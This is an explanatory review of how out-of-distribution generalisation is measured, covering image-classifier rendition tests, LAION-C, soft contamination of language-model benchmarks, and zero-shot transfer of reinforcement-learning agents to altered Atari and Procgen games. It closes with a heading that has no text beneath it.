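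The natural-only CLIP model averaged 21.98% on the original rendition tests, about four points more than on the cleaned versions. The model trained on the mixture with 16 million renditions scored almost the same on both. The photographs in the original tests had therefore raised the natural-only model's score and narrowed the gap between the two models. The strict filter also removed many genuine renditions, including about a third of ImageNet-Sketch, so some of the change may come from a difference in difficulty between the renditions it kept and those it removed.

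DomainNet's "real" domain has the opposite fault, since 111 of the 1,000 images checked were renditions. Researchers who train a model on that domain and test it on sketches have therefore already trained it on some renditions.

### A test meant to be absent from the web

Cleaning the training data requires access to them and a lot of computing. The 28 CLIP models in the 2024 study took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the training data for such models probably include most existing test domains. It calls for harder test data and a practical way to test CLIP after removing what the model learned from contaminated data.

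*LAION-C* instead changes the test. It applies six artificial distortions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. The distortions were chosen because they were expected to be rare even on the web. The test has 16 broad classes and over 130,000 images.

They tested 58 vision models along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. They also tested 19 people, who viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds. These are the highest accuracies in the published results, averaged over the five strengths:

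| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% |
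| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

The best single model averaged 67.5%, GPT-4o 54.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 19.9%. The paper's figure of 55.2% for the best human observer is the average of the six human scores in the table, each of which is the best result from a small group. Each person saw at most two of the distortions, so the average combines different people.

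The best models may have outscored people partly by using shortcuts. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and *LAION-C* suggests that models identify some of these pictures from the background that remains visible. The models' errors also differed considerably from people's. A model that scores higher than a person therefore isn't necessarily better at recognising the object.

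The high scores don't contradict the 17.81% on renditions, because the two tests remove different things. A photograph covered in stickers still has small areas of real texture, colour and background, while a pencil sketch usually has none. A web-trained model could do well on photographs with parts missing and still need drawings in its training data to recognise drawings.

The evidence that the distortions are new to web-trained models is indirect. The makers of LAION-C compared its average image features with those of LAION using FID, a measure that is higher when the features differ more. LAION-C scored about 70, and ImageNet-C, an older test with ordinary distortions such as blur and noise, scored about 40. LAION-C is therefore further from LAION overall, but LAION may still contain similar images. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, and the makers based their glitch effect on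 a publicly available program. They also point out that models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but a test can be hard because its distortions destroy information.

### How long such a test stays new

A test of this kind can lose its value as soon as someone trains on the distortions. When the makers fine-tuned a large model on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. They did this to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, but it also shows that a later model could score above 90% on some of the distortions just by training on them.

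Models could be trained on LAION-C's distortions without anyone copying the test images, because the code is public and an engineer could add vertical lines or checkerboards to training pictures as ordinary augmentation. *LAION-C* cites earlier work that found this problem with ImageNet-C, where some augmentation methods did well only because they resembled the benchmark's distortions. LAION-C's makers ask others not to train on it except for analysis, but they can't enforce this, and outsiders can't check whether developers with private training data have complied.

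LAION-C is most informative for models trained on data from before its release in 2025. For later models, evaluators could keep a few distortions secret and replace them regularly. Each replacement would make new scores harder to compare with old ones, because the new distortions might not be equally difficult.

### Rewritten test items in text

Language models have a similar problem, and text filters have trouble finding it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call soft contamination, which is training on items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They studied Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, and searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text.

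They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates, because the filters mostly detect shared strings of text.

The CodeForces figure is less certain than the MBPP figure. A language model judged which pairs were duplicates, and in a check against human labels it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. With hundreds of candidate pairs per problem, even a small error rate could give most problems a false duplicate. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. A stricter count, using only the closest match for each problem, gives 28% for CodeForces.

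Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how such duplicates affect scores. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score. Training on some items thus helped with other items of the same kind, much as training on other people's sketches helps a model with the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch.

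They tested the model on TrueDetective, a different set of mystery problems, to see whether the improvement carried over. Its score stayed near 28%. They call this pattern shallow generalisation, but the evidence for it is weak, because random guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective and the problems may just have been too hard for the model.

The other benchmarks gave mixed results. Rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 7 points on the unpractised half and by almost 12 points on HumanEval, a different programming test, so the improvement extended beyond MBPP. Rewritten versions of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles didn't help, and one kind of rewriting lowered the score by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 was poorly suited to that experiment because its training data already contained about half of ZebraLogic's test set word for word.

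In a more realistic experiment, the team mixed four rewritten versions of each practised MuSR problem into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, all three models they tried scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than they did without the duplicates. However, the team had estimated the number of duplicates per problem from MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR problems in the Olmo 3 data they searched. The duplicates also made up 5% of the fine-tuning set because it covered 125 practised problems at once.

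Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that developers may not need OOD generalisation if they can add every common task to the training data. For labelling drawings, the CLIP model that scores 42% on renditions is better than the one that scores 18%, whatever the reason. The reason matters for predicting how the model will do on a kind of picture missing from its training data, where the 18% is the more relevant figure.

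## How are games altered to test transfer, and how do trained agents fare?

Researchers who train an agent from scratch on one game know exactly what it has practised, whereas a model trained on web data may have seen drawings that nobody noticed were there. They can change one part of the game and measure how well the agent plays without more training. In most of these tests the agent does much worse than one trained on the changed game, but a few results show the opposite.

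### Five kinds of change

A game can change in appearance, layout, dynamics, reward or starting state. The right-hand column shows where an example of each change fits in Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, which divides a step of play into components.

| Change | Example | Component that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The aliens in Space Invaders become invisible | Observation |
| Layout | A wall stands in the middle of the Breakout screen | Starting state |
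| Dynamics | Cars in Freeway switch between two speeds | Transition rule |
| Reward | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 point instead of 10 | Reward |
| Starting state | The agent starts on the right of the grid instead of at the bottom | Starting state |

Changes in appearance can belong to different components. Wibowo and colleagues count a background colour that stays fixed during an episode as part of the starting state, moving lights as part of the transition rule, and the camera's position as part of the observation rule.

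Two changes to the same component can have very different effects. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for agents that drove under new conditions in CARLA, a driving simulator, without further training. One agent scored about 90 in training, 98 in slightly different weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. Both changes affect only the starting state, so researchers who claim an agent is robust should specify the change as well as the component.

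### One change at a time in a gridworld

For their own experiments, Wibowo and colleagues used a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles and a goal. They compared three standard learning methods. DQN estimates the total future reward of each action and usually picks the highest, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. Each agent trained for 250 episodes, then for another 150 after the researchers changed one component.

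They moved the agent's starting position, made the obstacles move, changed the rewards, or shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction. In the fifth test, they rounded the numbers from which the agent chose its actions. They combined performance and recovery into a score between 0 and 1:

score = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H) × (1 − G) × (1 − E)]

E is the success rate at the end, and G is how far it rose from its lowest point. T is the time to recover to 90% success, and H is the length of the period after the change. F is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it.

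| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Transition rule | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| Rounding of the agent's outputs | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered to 91% success by the end, while PPO reached only 40%. PPO did better than DQN with the shifted view. But each figure averages only five runs, and some of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

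The adjustment in F also rewards success before the change. DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes before its view shifted and 44% after, and the earlier success raised its F to 64%.

These experiments provide little evidence about zero-shot transfer, because the agents kept learning. The separate score for a change's immediate effect doesn't help much either. Wibowo and colleagues averaged success over the last 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change could move the average by at most two percentage points.

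### The Atari console's built-in modes

Many games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, came with alternative modes and difficulty settings. The Arcade Learning Environment, which researchers use to train agents on Atari games, includes 414 versions of 48 such games. Game designers made these versions to entertain people, not to favour or defeat a particular agent. Researchers can now also alter games themselves with tools such as HackAtari.

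In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) ran an early study of transfer between these modes. They trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default version of each of four games, then tested them without further training on nine other versions. For comparison, they trained new agents for 50 million frames on each of the nine. They also recorded the score from repeating whichever single action worked best.

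| Game and change | Trained on default | Trained on this version | One repeated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, the same with a harsher penalty for collisions | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| HERO, from level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 | 75.8 |
| HERO, from level 10 | 33.9 | 326.1 | 12.0 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
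| Space Invaders, moving shields | 258.9 | 753.6 | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140.4 | 698.5 | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179.0 | 518.0 | 174.6 |

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across lanes of traffic and scores for each crossing. Going up while avoiding cars works in every version of the game, but the DQN agents did not seem to have learned this strategy. In a version where the cars changed speed, the agents scored about half as much as agents trained on that version.

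In Space Invaders with moving shields, the transferred agents scored about a third as much as agents trained on that version. Repeating one action (last column) scored almost as much as the transferred agents when the aliens were hidden, and more when the ship was wider. The Breakout agents kept much more of their skill, scoring 43.4 compared with 1.8 for repeating one action.

HERO is a maze game that gets harder with each level. Agents trained on the default version could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4. Level 5 adds few new elements, but the agents did very badly when they started there. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorised routes through the early mazes.

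The researchers also tested the Freeway agents on the other versions every 500,000 frames during training. In the two versions with heavier traffic, scores rose at first and then fell as the agents kept training on the default game. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a system keeps improving on its training task by learning details that don't help elsewhere.

### Choosing a fair comparison

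An agent can score lower on a new version of a game because that version is harder or awards fewer points. In HERO, DQN averaged 9,034 when it trained and played on the default version, and 1,425 when it trained and played on the version that starts at level 5. The agent transferred from the default version to the level 5 version scored 82. This score is better compared with 1,425, because the game, the learning method and the length of training are then the same, and only the version used for training differs. Comparing it with 9,034 would attribute much of the difference in difficulty to poor transfer.

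This comparison isn't a useful test of transfer when the method can't learn the new version from scratch. In the two Freeway versions with more traffic, agents trained from scratch scored 4.8 and 0.0, less than an agent would get by repeating one action. They rarely reached the other side, so they had little reward to learn from. In the version with the harsher penalty, the transferred agents scored 0.1, slightly more than the 0.0 for agents trained from scratch, but this difference doesn't show whether they transferred well. Much better play was possible, since other DQN agents later scored 25.4 on both versions after training first on the default game.

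The HERO figure is also uncertain. The five agents that trained from level 5 had a standard deviation of 1,755 around their average of 1,425, and the average rose to 5,027 after another 50 million frames. The transferred agents still played badly by comparison, but the size of the gap depends on how long the other agents trained.

### Regularisation and fine-tuning

Farebrother and colleagues then tried to reduce overfitting with two standard methods, dropout and ℓ₂ regularisation. Dropout switches off random units during training, which discourages the network from depending on any few of them. ℓ₂ regularisation penalises large weights.

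Using both regularisation methods together raised the score of agents trained on default Freeway from 15.8 to 20.6 on the version where cars change speed. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the average score rose from 258.9 to 456.0, though the regularised agents' scores varied widely. The researchers chose the regularisation strength on Freeway, partly based on evaluation performance, so the Freeway gain may be optimistic.

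In Breakout, regularisation reduced the score on the default game from 72.5 to 34.1 and the score with hidden bricks from 43.4 to 31.0. The regularised agents therefore lost very little when the bricks disappeared, but they played both versions worse. As with image classifiers, an agent with a smaller drop can still be worse overall.

Regularisation helped more when the agents continued training on the new version. The table gives results after 50 million frames of this fine-tuning. These agents had 100 million frames of training in total, so the second column is the fairer comparison.

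| Game and change | From scratch, 50 million | From scratch, 100 million | Fine-tuned, no regularisation | Fine-tuned after regularised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 4.8 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Freeway, cars change speed | 29.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 |
| HERO, from level 5 | 1,425.2 | 5,026.8 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 67.6 | 55.2 | 69.1 | 96.1 |
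| Space Invaders, moving shields | 753.6 | 979.7 | 926.1 | 1,033.5 |

An agent can thus fail a zero-shot test and still have learned something useful for the new version, though it may be something quite simple. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned Freeway agents learned faster because they already tended to go up, so they reached the other side and got a reward more often.

### When several things change at once

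Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, studied all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Space Invaders has 32 versions because players can independently switch five changes on or off, such as making the aliens invisible or their bombs fall faster. Breakout has 24 versions and Freeway has 16.

Agents were trained on each version for 200 million steps using Rainbow-IQN, an improved form of DQN. The agents from each default game were then tested on its other versions, and their scores were divided by those of agents trained on those versions. Transfer was best in Breakout, but the transferred agents usually did worse than those trained on the version itself.

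Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to test which changes affected scores. This method checks whether scores differ between groups by more than the spread within the groups would explain. Every change except zigzagging bombs in Space Invaders significantly affected zero-shot scores. The largest effects came from a wider cannon in Space Invaders, different scoring rules in Breakout and heavier traffic in Freeway.

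The effect of one change also depended on which others were present. Rusu and colleagues say that these interactions explain much of the variation in zero-shot scores. Their test statistics suggest that interactions mattered more in Space Invaders than in Freeway, where the amount of traffic mattered most. A benchmark that tests each change separately can therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent will handle several together.

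Part of this may come from how the test adds effects. Suppose two changes each halve a score of 800. Each change alone removes 400 points, so adding the losses predicts a score of 0 with both. If each change still halves the score when they occur together, the result is 200, and the 200-point difference counts as an interaction. Rusu and colleagues analysed raw scores, so some of their interactions could arise this way, without one change making an agent more or less sensitive to the other.

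Agents fine-tuned on the new version for 10 million steps, a twentieth of their original training, mostly did better than both unadapted agents and agents trained from scratch for the same time. But for each version and method, Rusu and colleagues reported the top three agents from a search over settings, so the scores are probably higher than a typical training run would give.

They also found that training on the default game was often not the best choice. The three best agents trained on other versions reached a median of over 40% of the comparison score in every game, more than agents trained on the default game achieved. However, researchers can only identify those three by first testing agents on the new version.

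### Altered Breakout and Amidar

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues made versions of Breakout in which objects moved by the same rules but stood in different places. They wanted to show that a system can transfer better if it learns cause and effect. Their Schema Network learns how objects affect each other, such as which collisions earn points, and then plans actions that lead to a reward.

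They compared the Schema Network with A3C, which learns a policy without such rules. The network needs a list of objects rather than a picture, so they also tested an A3C agent that received similar information. The table gives average scores without further training.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
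| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network did much better in every version. In a separate test, agents lost a point instead of earning one when they hit bricks of certain colours. These bricks were placed at random during training but filled one half of the wall in the test. The Schema Network tended to aim for the other half, while A3C showed no preference.

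We can't tell how much skill the A3C agent lost on the altered games, because Kansky and colleagues do not report its score on the standard game. It may never have played well, since it had trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with 50 million in the DQN study. They also give no scores for A3C agents trained on each altered version. The Schema Network did transfer well, but they gave it a description of the objects and tested it where the rules of motion had not changed.

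*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied unfamiliar situations in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. It distinguished states the agent reaches through its own play, states it could reach but normally doesn't, and states that can't occur in ordinary play.

To create states of the second kind, the researchers started agents from positions that human players or other agents had reached, or made them take some actions they would not have chosen. They created impossible states by editing the game directly, and trained a separate agent on each edited version for comparison, much as Farebrother and colleagues did with the Atari modes. An agent that fails in a state it could have reached may be unable to recover from a single unusual move, even in the unedited game.

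### New levels under the same rules

Procgen is a narrower test than an altered game, because its training and test levels come from the same generator. Only the layout, appearance and starting positions vary within each of its 16 games. Agents usually train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also describes a harder setting with 500 levels and 200 million steps.

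The generalisation gap, which is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on the test levels, measures how much an agent depends on having practised particular levels. A small gap does not show that the agent could cope with a new rule or with objects in places where the generator never puts them. For example, an agent can do well on new levels of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, and still fail when someone moves the coin from its usual position.

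Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) use a small maze in *DRED* to explain how the gap arises. Blue tiles lead to the goal, but the agent sees only the tiles next to its own position. If each training level starts with a different view, the agent can learn to recognise the level and follow a memorised route instead of the blue tiles. It will then go wrong in a new level that starts with a familiar view.

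Something similar seems to happen in Procgen. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and tried to identify which level an agent was playing from the activity in its network. A linear classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

They use an earlier mathematical result that limits the gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

n is the number of training levels, and total future reward lies between −D/2 and D/2. I is the mutual information between the level and the policy, which measures how much the agent's choice of actions reveals about which level it is in. If I stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the limit. Adding levels can also reduce I, because it is harder for a network of fixed size to recognise each one.

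The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise to new ones depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels were enough for similar scores on training and test levels in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In Procgen, it took more than 10,000 levels to minimise the gap between training and test scores. Training on more levels usually takes more steps. Atari modes can't provide this kind of variety, because games with several versions have fewer than ten on average.

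The gap can also be small only because agents do badly on both the training and test levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, notes that this happens in some games. When Garcin and colleagues compared ways of choosing which levels to practise, the method with the smallest gap had the lowest test scores, because it made learning worse on the training levels too. Researchers should therefore report the test score as well as the gap.

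### Training without noise for a noisy game

Rusu and colleagues found that agents trained on standard Breakout did better on Timed Breakout than agents trained on Timed Breakout for just as long. In Timed Breakout, the ball moves as usual but the screen shows the time instead of the score. This result is an exception to the expectation that an agent does best on the version it trained on. In line with that expectation, Farebrother and colleagues describe the score from training on a version from scratch as a theoretical upper bound on what DQN can achieve on it.

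In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compared agents trained with and without noise in 60 versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. They tested both groups with noise and looked for cases where the agents trained without it did better. The name comes from tennis, where a player may learn the basic strokes better indoors, without wind.

The researchers added the noise to the transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. They added random amounts to these probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1. A ghost in PacMan could occasionally jump to a place that no legal move would reach. They drew new random amounts before every game, at either a low or a high level of noise.

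In several of the noisy games, agents trained without noise did better than agents trained with it, at both noise levels and with two learning methods. Each result averages 500 trained agents, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. The same happened with a more meaningful change to PacMan, where agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

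The effect did not appear on some PacMan grids, where the agents trained with noise did better. Bono and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what each agent explores. When both kinds of agent had tried mostly the same actions in the same states, the one trained without noise did as well or better. It tended to do worse when their experience differed, perhaps because it had never practised in situations that occur only with noise.

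The evidence for this explanation is somewhat inconsistent. On average, the two agents' experience differed more in the games where training with noise was better. But Bono and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 in PacMan between this difference and the advantage of training without noise. As they define the two quantities, a positive correlation suggests the opposite relationship, so the definition or the sign may be wrong.

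No agent can, on average, beat the best policy for a noisy game in that game, so the agents trained without noise could do better only because those trained with noise had not found that policy after 1,000 episodes. Noise probably made it harder for them to learn which actions led to reward. Bono and colleagues wrote their own small versions of the games, and in the main experiments their agents stored a separate value for each state and action instead of using a neural network. The researchers leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning.

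Some evidence from neural networks suggests that a mismatch can help in the opposite direction, when an agent is trained with noise and tested without it. Wibowo and colleagues take results from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark in which PPO agents learned to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. An agent trained with random noise in its rewards scored 6,812 when tested without noise, compared with 5,751 for one trained without it. The comparison covers one task and one learning method, and they make no claim about statistical significance.

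## Does failing an easier version of a game prove that an agent learned a shortcut?

An agent that fails an easier version of a game may have relied on a shortcut, but the failure alone doesn't prove it. The change may also have removed the agent's source of points or made the screen look unfamiliar. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because an agent that can no longer recognise the ball in Pong needs different training from one that never learned to follow it.

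### The argument from easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that such failures do reveal shortcuts. Most earlier robustness tests made a task harder, and people also struggle when a task gets harder. The researchers therefore tested agents on simplified games. Their argument has five steps:

1. A lower score on a harder version may show only that the version is harder.
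2. If people do no worse on an altered version, it is not harder.
3. An agent that has learned the game properly should then do no worse on it either.
4. Trained agents do much worse on many such versions.
5. These agents must therefore have relied on something that worked only in the original game, which is a shortcut.

The experiments give good evidence that agents do worse on the altered versions. But a version that is easier for people may not be easier for every agent that has learned the game.

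### A Pong opponent that freezes

The altered games come from HackAtari, software that edits a game's memory while the game runs. Atari games don't come with readable source code, so researchers had to work out which memory cells control what. In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* how they made a "lazy" opponent for Pong. The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game ignores the new value and overwrites it at the next step. At each step, HackAtari compares the ball's current and previous positions to find its direction. While the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height at which it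 hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent can move again.

In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's. When the opponent freezes, this strategy stops working just as the agent has to return the ball, but a player who watches the ball is unaffected.

### People and agents on 15 games

Blüml and colleagues trained agents on the original games for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. They then tested the agents on altered versions without further training. People practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

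People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Agents trained with IMPALA, one of several learning methods in the study, lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15. The argument for a shortcut depends on the altered game being easier, so the results for Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man shouldn't count, because people also did worse in them. In at least 8 of the other 13 games, people improved while IMPALA agents lost more than half their score.

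The paper's main text gives 134 participants, but elsewhere it gives 160 who completed the study and 128 who remained after exclusions. It also gives the number of altered versions as 30 in one place and 32 in another. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern. However, if each person played one game, each game had only eight or nine players, so the human averages for single games are uncertain.

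The Pong results show how much agents can differ. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

| | Ordinary opponent | Freezing opponent |
|---|---|---|
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| PPO agents | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA agents | 9 | 6 |

The PPO agents went from winning easily to losing badly, as we would expect if they had used the opponent's paddle as a guide. The IMPALA agents lost only three points and still did far better than people. Both methods trained on the same game, so training on ordinary Pong can produce this shortcut but doesn't always do so.

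### Is the easier version easier for an agent?

One way to find out is to train new agents on the altered version. Delfosse and colleagues did this in a smaller study, with 10 million frames of training and three agents for each result. They averaged the human scores over at least three people.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same PPO agents, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original game | People, altered game |
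|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars move in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
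| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In Pong, agents that trained against the freezing opponent scored 18.1, so the altered game is easy for this kind of agent. The transferred agents scored −12.6, which must be due to what they learned in the original game. The same reasoning applies to the different maze in Ms. Pac-Man, where Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorised a route instead of learning to navigate.

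Failing the easier version of Kangaroo or Donkey Kong does not prove that an agent learned a shortcut, because agents trained on the altered versions also scored 0. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a joey, but can also earn points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safer for a person, but it also removes the rewards an agent is most likely to find by chance. An agent trained from scratch may therefore never discover that climbing earns points.

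An agent that learned to score by punching monkeys wasn't doing what the designers wanted, but the original game rewarded it for this. Without the monkeys, its score would fall to 0 even if it played exactly as before. The fault here is in the reward, whereas in the Pong case the reward was fine and the agent used an unreliable cue to earn it.

A higher human score doesn't necessarily mean the game is easier, either. HackAtari's list of available changes, *Modified Atari Games*, labels the Asterix version used in the human study "more difficult", yet people scored higher on it. Scores can rise on a harder version if its objects are worth more points. Asking players how hard they found each version, or counting how often they lost a life, would measure difficulty better than the score alone.

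The HackAtari researchers have since acknowledged much of this problem. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many of the Atari games as new programs whose rules are easier to edit. They found similar losses when they tested PPO agents on altered versions of 15 games, including some simplified ones. But they warn that not every change makes a meaningful test, since some alter the objective, the difficulty or the best way to play. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and distinguishing simplifications from harder versions. They don't ask researchers to report the scores of agents trained on the altered game, although the Kangaroo result shows why these are needed.

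### Practice and prior knowledge

People could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' parameters stayed fixed. People also played the original first, so they had already played for 25 to 30 minutes when they started the altered version, compared with 10 to 15 minutes when they started the scored session on the original. Some of their improvement may therefore be due to practice. A fairer design would have half the participants play the altered version first, or include a group that played the original twice.

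After 200 million frames of training, a PPO agent scored 18 in Pong, where the maximum is 21, so an easier opponent could raise its score by at most three points but lower it by up to 39. People started at −15.2 and had much more room to improve. Practice and room to improve can explain why people gained and the agents didn't, but not why the agents lost 33 points.

People also bring knowledge from outside the game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps by changing the graphics of a simple platform game. In some versions, plain coloured blocks replaced recognisable objects, so players could no longer tell by looking that a ladder was for climbing or that spikes were dangerous. The goal and layout could stay the same. When players could not use some of this knowledge, the time they needed to finish rose from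 about 2 minutes to over 20.

Most people who play Pong already know that they have to hit the ball, and they expect it to keep moving when the opponent stands still. A network with random initial parameters starts without this knowledge. During its training, the rules "go where the ball is going" and "go where the opponent's paddle is" produce nearly the same moves, and the score doesn't indicate which rule a person would consider correct.

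This explains how an agent could come to rely on the opponent's paddle, but doing so is still a shortcut, even if nothing in training could have taught the agent otherwise. The objection is stronger against the paper's title. If people do well on altered games because they have spent years handling balls and crossing roads, the comparison shows how much knowledge the agents lack, but not that people would learn better from the same experience. Researchers could test that by repeating the study with disguised graphics, so that people would also have to work out from the score what the objects do.

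### Unfamiliar pictures

An agent might know how to play but fail to recognise the situation, much as a classifier may fail on a sketch because pencil lines look unfamiliar. Giving every Freeway car the same colour reduced the PPO agents' score from 31.4 to 24.6 (see the table above), although the traffic moved as usual. *JAXtari* reports that pixel-based agents failed in several games when the drawings of objects were replaced but the rules stayed the same.

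Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They trimmed part of the empty border around the screen, which shifted the whole game slightly within the picture without cutting any of it off. PPO agents that learned from pixels lost 88% of their performance. Their strategy would still have worked, because every object was in the same place relative to the others.

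Changing the rules also changes the images an agent sees, so the PPO agents might have failed because frames with a motionless paddle were unfamiliar, even if they had never used the paddle as a guide. IMPALA's performance dropped only slightly, so these frames don't confuse every network, but they may still have confused the PPO agents.

### How the scoring changes the loss

Researchers often convert scores to a human-normalised scale before they average across games, because a point in Pong and a point in Donkey Kong are not comparable:

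normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 1 is human level, and 0 is no better than random actions. When the human score also changes between versions, the choice of human baseline matters. With −20.1 as the score for random play, which Delfosse and colleagues measured against the freezing opponent, the IMPALA agents' Pong scores work out as follows:

| Human baseline | Ordinary opponent | Freezing opponent | Loss |
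|---|---|---|---|
| People's score on the original for both | 5.9 | 5.3 | 10% |
| People's score on each version | 5.9 | 3.3 | 44% |

IMPALA lost the same three points in both rows, but in the second, most of its decline relative to people comes from people scoring higher. Comparing an agent with people on each version is a reasonable way to measure relative skill, but it can make the agent seem to have lost ability when its play barely changed. Papers should therefore report the raw scores as well.

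Averaging can also hide failures. Derstroff and colleagues tested PPO agents on HackAtari versions of ten games and found a loss of only 7%, much smaller than the collapses in the 2025 study. They used the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of results, so up to a quarter of the runs could have failed completely without affecting that figure. They also measured performance relative to the lowest possible score instead of human play, and the result depends on which altered games are included. The 7% therefore doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it is a reason not to quote one typical loss for all agents and changes.

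### Agents that receive objects

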